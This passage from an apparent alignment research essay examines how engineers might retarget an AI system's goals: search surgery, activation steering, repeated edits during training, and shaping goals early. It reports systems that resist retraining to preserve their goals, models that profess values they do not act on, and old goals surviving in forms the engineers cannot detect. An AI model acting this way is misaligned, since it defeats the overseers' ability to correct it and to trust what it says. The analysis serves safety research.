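If a plan's score under the new goal is unrelated to its score under the old one, the ten plans are in effect a random sample. The best of *k* random plans lands, on average, *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way up the ranking. For ten plans this is 10/11, or about the 91st percentile. About 91,000 of the million plans would still serve the new goal better, and a full search would have found the best one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9.

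The result changes a great deal with what the proposer passes on.

| Plans that reach the final step | Expected position of the chosen plan under the new goal |
|---|---|
| 10 at random | 91st percentile |
| 999 at random | 99.9th percentile |
| 10 at random from the best fifth under the new goal | 98th percentile |
| 10 at random from the worst fifth under the new goal | 18th percentile |
| The 10 worst under the new goal | Better than only 9 of the million |
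| 9 at random and 1 from the best 1,000 under the new goal | About the 99.95th percentile |

When the goals conflict, the edit achieves little. All ten plans serve the old goal well, so the system keeps pursuing it whichever plan the final step chooses. An engineer who inspected only the final step would find the correct target and might conclude that the edit had worked.

The last row shows why retraining the proposer could help quickly. The proposer needs to suggest only one good plan, because the final step will pick it out. The final step's scores could even serve as the proposer's training signal, but any mistake in the new target would then spread to the proposer as well.

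In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the reader who brought up Stockfish expected that finding new shortcuts would take "an entirely parallel learning process". Another reader was less worried that a retargeted AI would fall behind its rivals, because people with the tools to retarget one AI could probably retarget all the important ones. The reader thought these AIs would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. This plan requires everyone with a capable AI to use the tools.

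### Removing heuristics and rebuilding them

Ruthenis's surgery would delete the heuristics so that they could not interfere with the new target. The system would keep only the skill that the search had already recovered from them. He wants to operate just after the search forms, when it has recovered the least. Waiting would save more of the skill, but it would also give the heuristics' purposes more time to become part of the search.

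The search would then have to build new heuristics. Rats do this when they turn planned actions into habits, but they keep the rest of what they have learned, and their brains go on changing as they practise. *Value Formation* itself points out that a network with fixed weights can't form new heuristics as it runs. It could reason its way to a new rule and keep it in memory, but turning the rule into a quick response would take more training, which might also bring back what the engineers removed.

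In a footnote to *Value Formation*, Ruthenis acknowledged another gap. To rebuild its skills, the system has to find useful problems for its search to solve, for example by noticing that it drives badly in rain and deciding to practise. This requires either a structure that manages the search or a world model that includes the system itself. If that structure is one of the heuristics, the surgery deletes it. Ruthenis suggested that engineers might have to distinguish it from the other heuristics or write it by hand, but he had not yet assessed how feasible this was.

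Removing the heuristics wholesale would also delete the planner if Turner or Foster is right about what planning is made of. It is therefore an option only if the search became a distinct part of the network despite developing among the heuristics.

### Recent attempts to edit targets

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for where a Qwen model with 32 billion weights represents its choice of which part of a coding task to do next. Their prompts listed two to four jobs for a program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text, whose combined output represents the next job before the model starts writing it. When they copied this output from the model's run on a Python program into its run on a C++ program, the model wrote the copied job in C++ in up to 96% of cases,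 counting partial versions.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 attention heads read from the task description, substituting a different task. They kept the substitution in place for every later word because the model seems to keep rereading its instructions as it writes. The model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

This is good evidence that a network can have a replaceable target, but the target came from the prompt, so anyone who wants the model to do a different job can rewrite the prompt. A goal that the system brings to many situations is stored in its weights, and there may be no text to rewrite. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried to read the intentions of a model that gave bad advice on many subjects after training on risky financial advice. When a user complained about her husband, they could read that the model was about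 to recommend drastic action. They present these readings as examples and did not try to replace the intention.

When they stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did most of the jobs, apparently because other heads took over. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. Someone trying to remove an old goal could likewise disable the parts that represent it most clearly but leave others that can do the same work.

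An edit can also produce the desired output without changing what the model reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's activity, with copying in the activity the network naturally has when it does the desired task. Replacing the activity at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it through all the remaining layers. Successful steering may therefore push the model toward an answer without creating the internal state that normally leads to it. For example, a planner edited this way might name the church as its destination but still work out a route to the harbour.

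Results from robots are weaker. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that replacing a robot controller's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different target changed the joint commands by 0.030 radians on average. The commands shifted toward the other target by only 0.56 mm (95% interval −0.019 to 1.299 mm), so the real shift could be zero. *Editing the Goal* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier work. One researcher made a robot controller reproduce tasks by inserting activity recorded from the words of its instructions. Another group steered features in the movement-generating part of a newer controller, which mostly worsened the robot's performance instead of redirecting it. This contrast fits the idea that edits work better where the target enters the system than where the system acts on it.

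Making an edit last within one answer seems to be a smaller problem. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model to express less doubt by repeating the edit at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, and removed 99–100% of detected doubt as far as the 50th paragraph. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering into permanent changes to the weights. Both papers address behaviour rather than goals, and keeping an edit in place while a finished model runs is much easier than keeping it there while the model learns.

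### Retargeting while training continues

Wentworth's fallback is to retarget the network repeatedly during training. This doesn't require a stage without goals, because engineers would correct each wrong goal while it was still weak. But the reward that produced the wrong goal would keep shaping the network after each edit.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an edit reduces the network's pull toward the harbour to zero, and that every 1,000 updates restore a tenth of what is still missing. Without further edits, half the pull returns after about 6,600 updates. Repeating the edit every 1,000 updates keeps the pull at or below 10% of its original strength, but only if the edits reach every representation of the harbour in the network. If they miss one, training will strengthen it because it still leads to reward. Repeated editing could therefore leave the network with the old goal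 in a form the engineers can't find with their tools.

Engineers could try three ways to stop training from restoring the old goal. They could freeze the weights that hold the new target, but the other weights might learn to bypass them. They could stop training the system on reward, but its search might then stay half-formed. They could also change the reward to favour the new target, but they would then need a reward that captures what they want, and retargeting was meant to save them from relying on one.

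Developers could also continue training only on tasks where the old and new goals lead to the same action. An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests they would have to choose those tasks very carefully. The models in the experiment assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. The researchers trained a model first on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

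The reverse experiment produced a smaller change, but still a large one. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time after the ambiguous examples, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. The researchers instilled these motives with documents, not by editing the network, but a retargeted goal would be at the same risk. A developer would have to remove nearly every task on which the old goal earned more than the new one, and recognising all of them in a large training set is hard.

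Further training of a language model may restore the base model's habits rather than an old goal. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour after a little more training, and that models with more alignment training returned faster. They explain this with a theorem that treats a model as a way of compressing its data. If the pretraining data is *k* times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of training on something else worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The theorem makes simplifying assumptions about the data, and it doesn't cover a direct edit, which involves no training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples most likely to cause this reversion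 are those that differ most from the aligned model's predictions. Leaving out such examples might also protect an edit.

A capable system might protect its own goal. Turner's diamond-seeking robot eventually learns how training changes it and acts to keep its interest in diamonds, and Ruthenis expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to do something similar. If engineers had already retargeted the system, it would preserve the new goal, including any mistakes in it, but if they had waited too long, it would protect the old goal from them.

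A reader of Wentworth's proposal suggested restarting training instead of editing the network. Researchers would detect the search, read its target, and, if the target was wrong, start again with different training settings. They might be able to stop each run early, because the search could acquire a stable target well before the end. Restarting avoids damaging a working network, and it works even if the search isn't separable. But if researchers restarted until they read a good target, they would also select networks whose bad targets they had misread as good.

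### Shaping goals from the start

Under shard theory, developers could influence goals as they form. In Ruthenis's summary of this approach, they try to give the AI at least one strong shard that values people and can influence how the AI reflects on its values. The AI may also care about other things, but when it settles what it wants overall, that shard should ensure that people count for a lot.

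Ruthenis doubts that this would work, even if the shard were a good one. The AI might conclude that it values humanity only as an example of something more abstract, and then exchange people for a better example, much as his vain man exchanges cars for yachts. He also expects that the AI would exploit any flaw in the shard when merging its values. If the shard ignored minor injuries and another shard favored them, the combined goal could permit them. Turner did not see why the shard had to be perfect, and asked why a shard that values people would support plans in which people die.

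How much early training fixes a language model's values seems to depend on the data used in later training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions that models took on subjects such as immigration at checkpoints throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, set these positions quickly. In one small Llama model, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of that stage. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed little, but the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers used pairs of answers with clearly different values, this later training could change the model's positions.

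Baines and colleagues likewise found that an early motive lasted only while later examples left the choice of motive open. Early shaping also had less effect when the later stage used reinforcement learning. The charter documents raised one model's charter-following by 34% over a comparison model when the later stage used supervised examples, but by 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The documents' effect extended only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated, raising compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model.

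Retargeting may not need to start at the beginning of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining with models trained on them only in its final 1%. After post-training, the first group gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%.

None of these experiments tests shard theory directly, because they begin with language models that already know a lot, and most of them shape values with text. The first rewards may matter more for an agent that starts with random weights. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, kept valuing features of the first object they had learned to seek. But in language models, whether a motive survives seems to depend less on the order of training than on whether later examples contradict it.

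Checking whether early shaping has worked is also hard. The model that switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. Some models trained with written reasoning quoted phrases from the charter before choosing profit. Developers would have to test what a model does when its possible goals conflict, because its answers about its values could be misleading.

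### Adjusting several influences, or building in a target

If a system's goals consist of many contextual influences, engineers could adjust them one by one, starting with those that matter most. Researchers did this kind of editing with the cheese channels in the maze network and with small sets of weights in the Craftax agent. It doesn't require a separable search, but it works only on tendencies that training has already produced.

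It would also be hard to find every influence. If a system had 20 influences and engineers had a 95% chance of finding each, they would find them all only about 36% of the time. A correction may not work in every context either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that when training on bad behaviour makes a model broadly misaligned, later fine-tuning fixes it in chat but not in other settings. And if Ruthenis is right that a system merges its purposes as it thinks, adjusting the separate influences doesn't determine what the merged goal will be.

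Engineers could avoid much of this by designing the planner themselves. Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal pointed out that retargeting also works if programmers build the general-purpose search, as in some forms of reinforcement learning with a world model. The programmers could then look for concepts in the learned world model and set the value of each to high, low or neutral. It wouldn't matter whether training produces planning before goals, because the search and the place for its target would exist from the start.

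Goal-conditioned robots already have an input for a target, and something similar may be possible in language models. Shih and colleagues trained a model on the intermediate steps of a simple task that required tracking a changing value. This created an internal register that they could edit. When they changed the value in the register, the model applied its next operation to the new value. A register for the target of a plan would be much more complicated, but the experiment shows that training can make part of a network's state replaceable.

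A system with a target input can still have other goals, as the humanoid robot's preference for moving like a person shows. Learned parts around a planner could acquire less desirable preferences. A system with a built-in planner may also perform worse than one that training has shaped freely. If so, developers under competitive pressure might add more and more learned shortcuts to the system.

The commenter listed further problems. Engineers have to decide which concepts the system should value and by how much, and those concepts may stop fitting as the system learns more or considers plans unlike anything it has met. The system's intentions may be especially hard to read, because researchers ordinarily interpret a network by showing it some input and looking at what responds, and they can't show it an intention. A young system may also be able to plan before it has learned the concepts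 that people want it to value. The commenter thought a good sandbox, which limits what the system can affect, might keep it safe until then.
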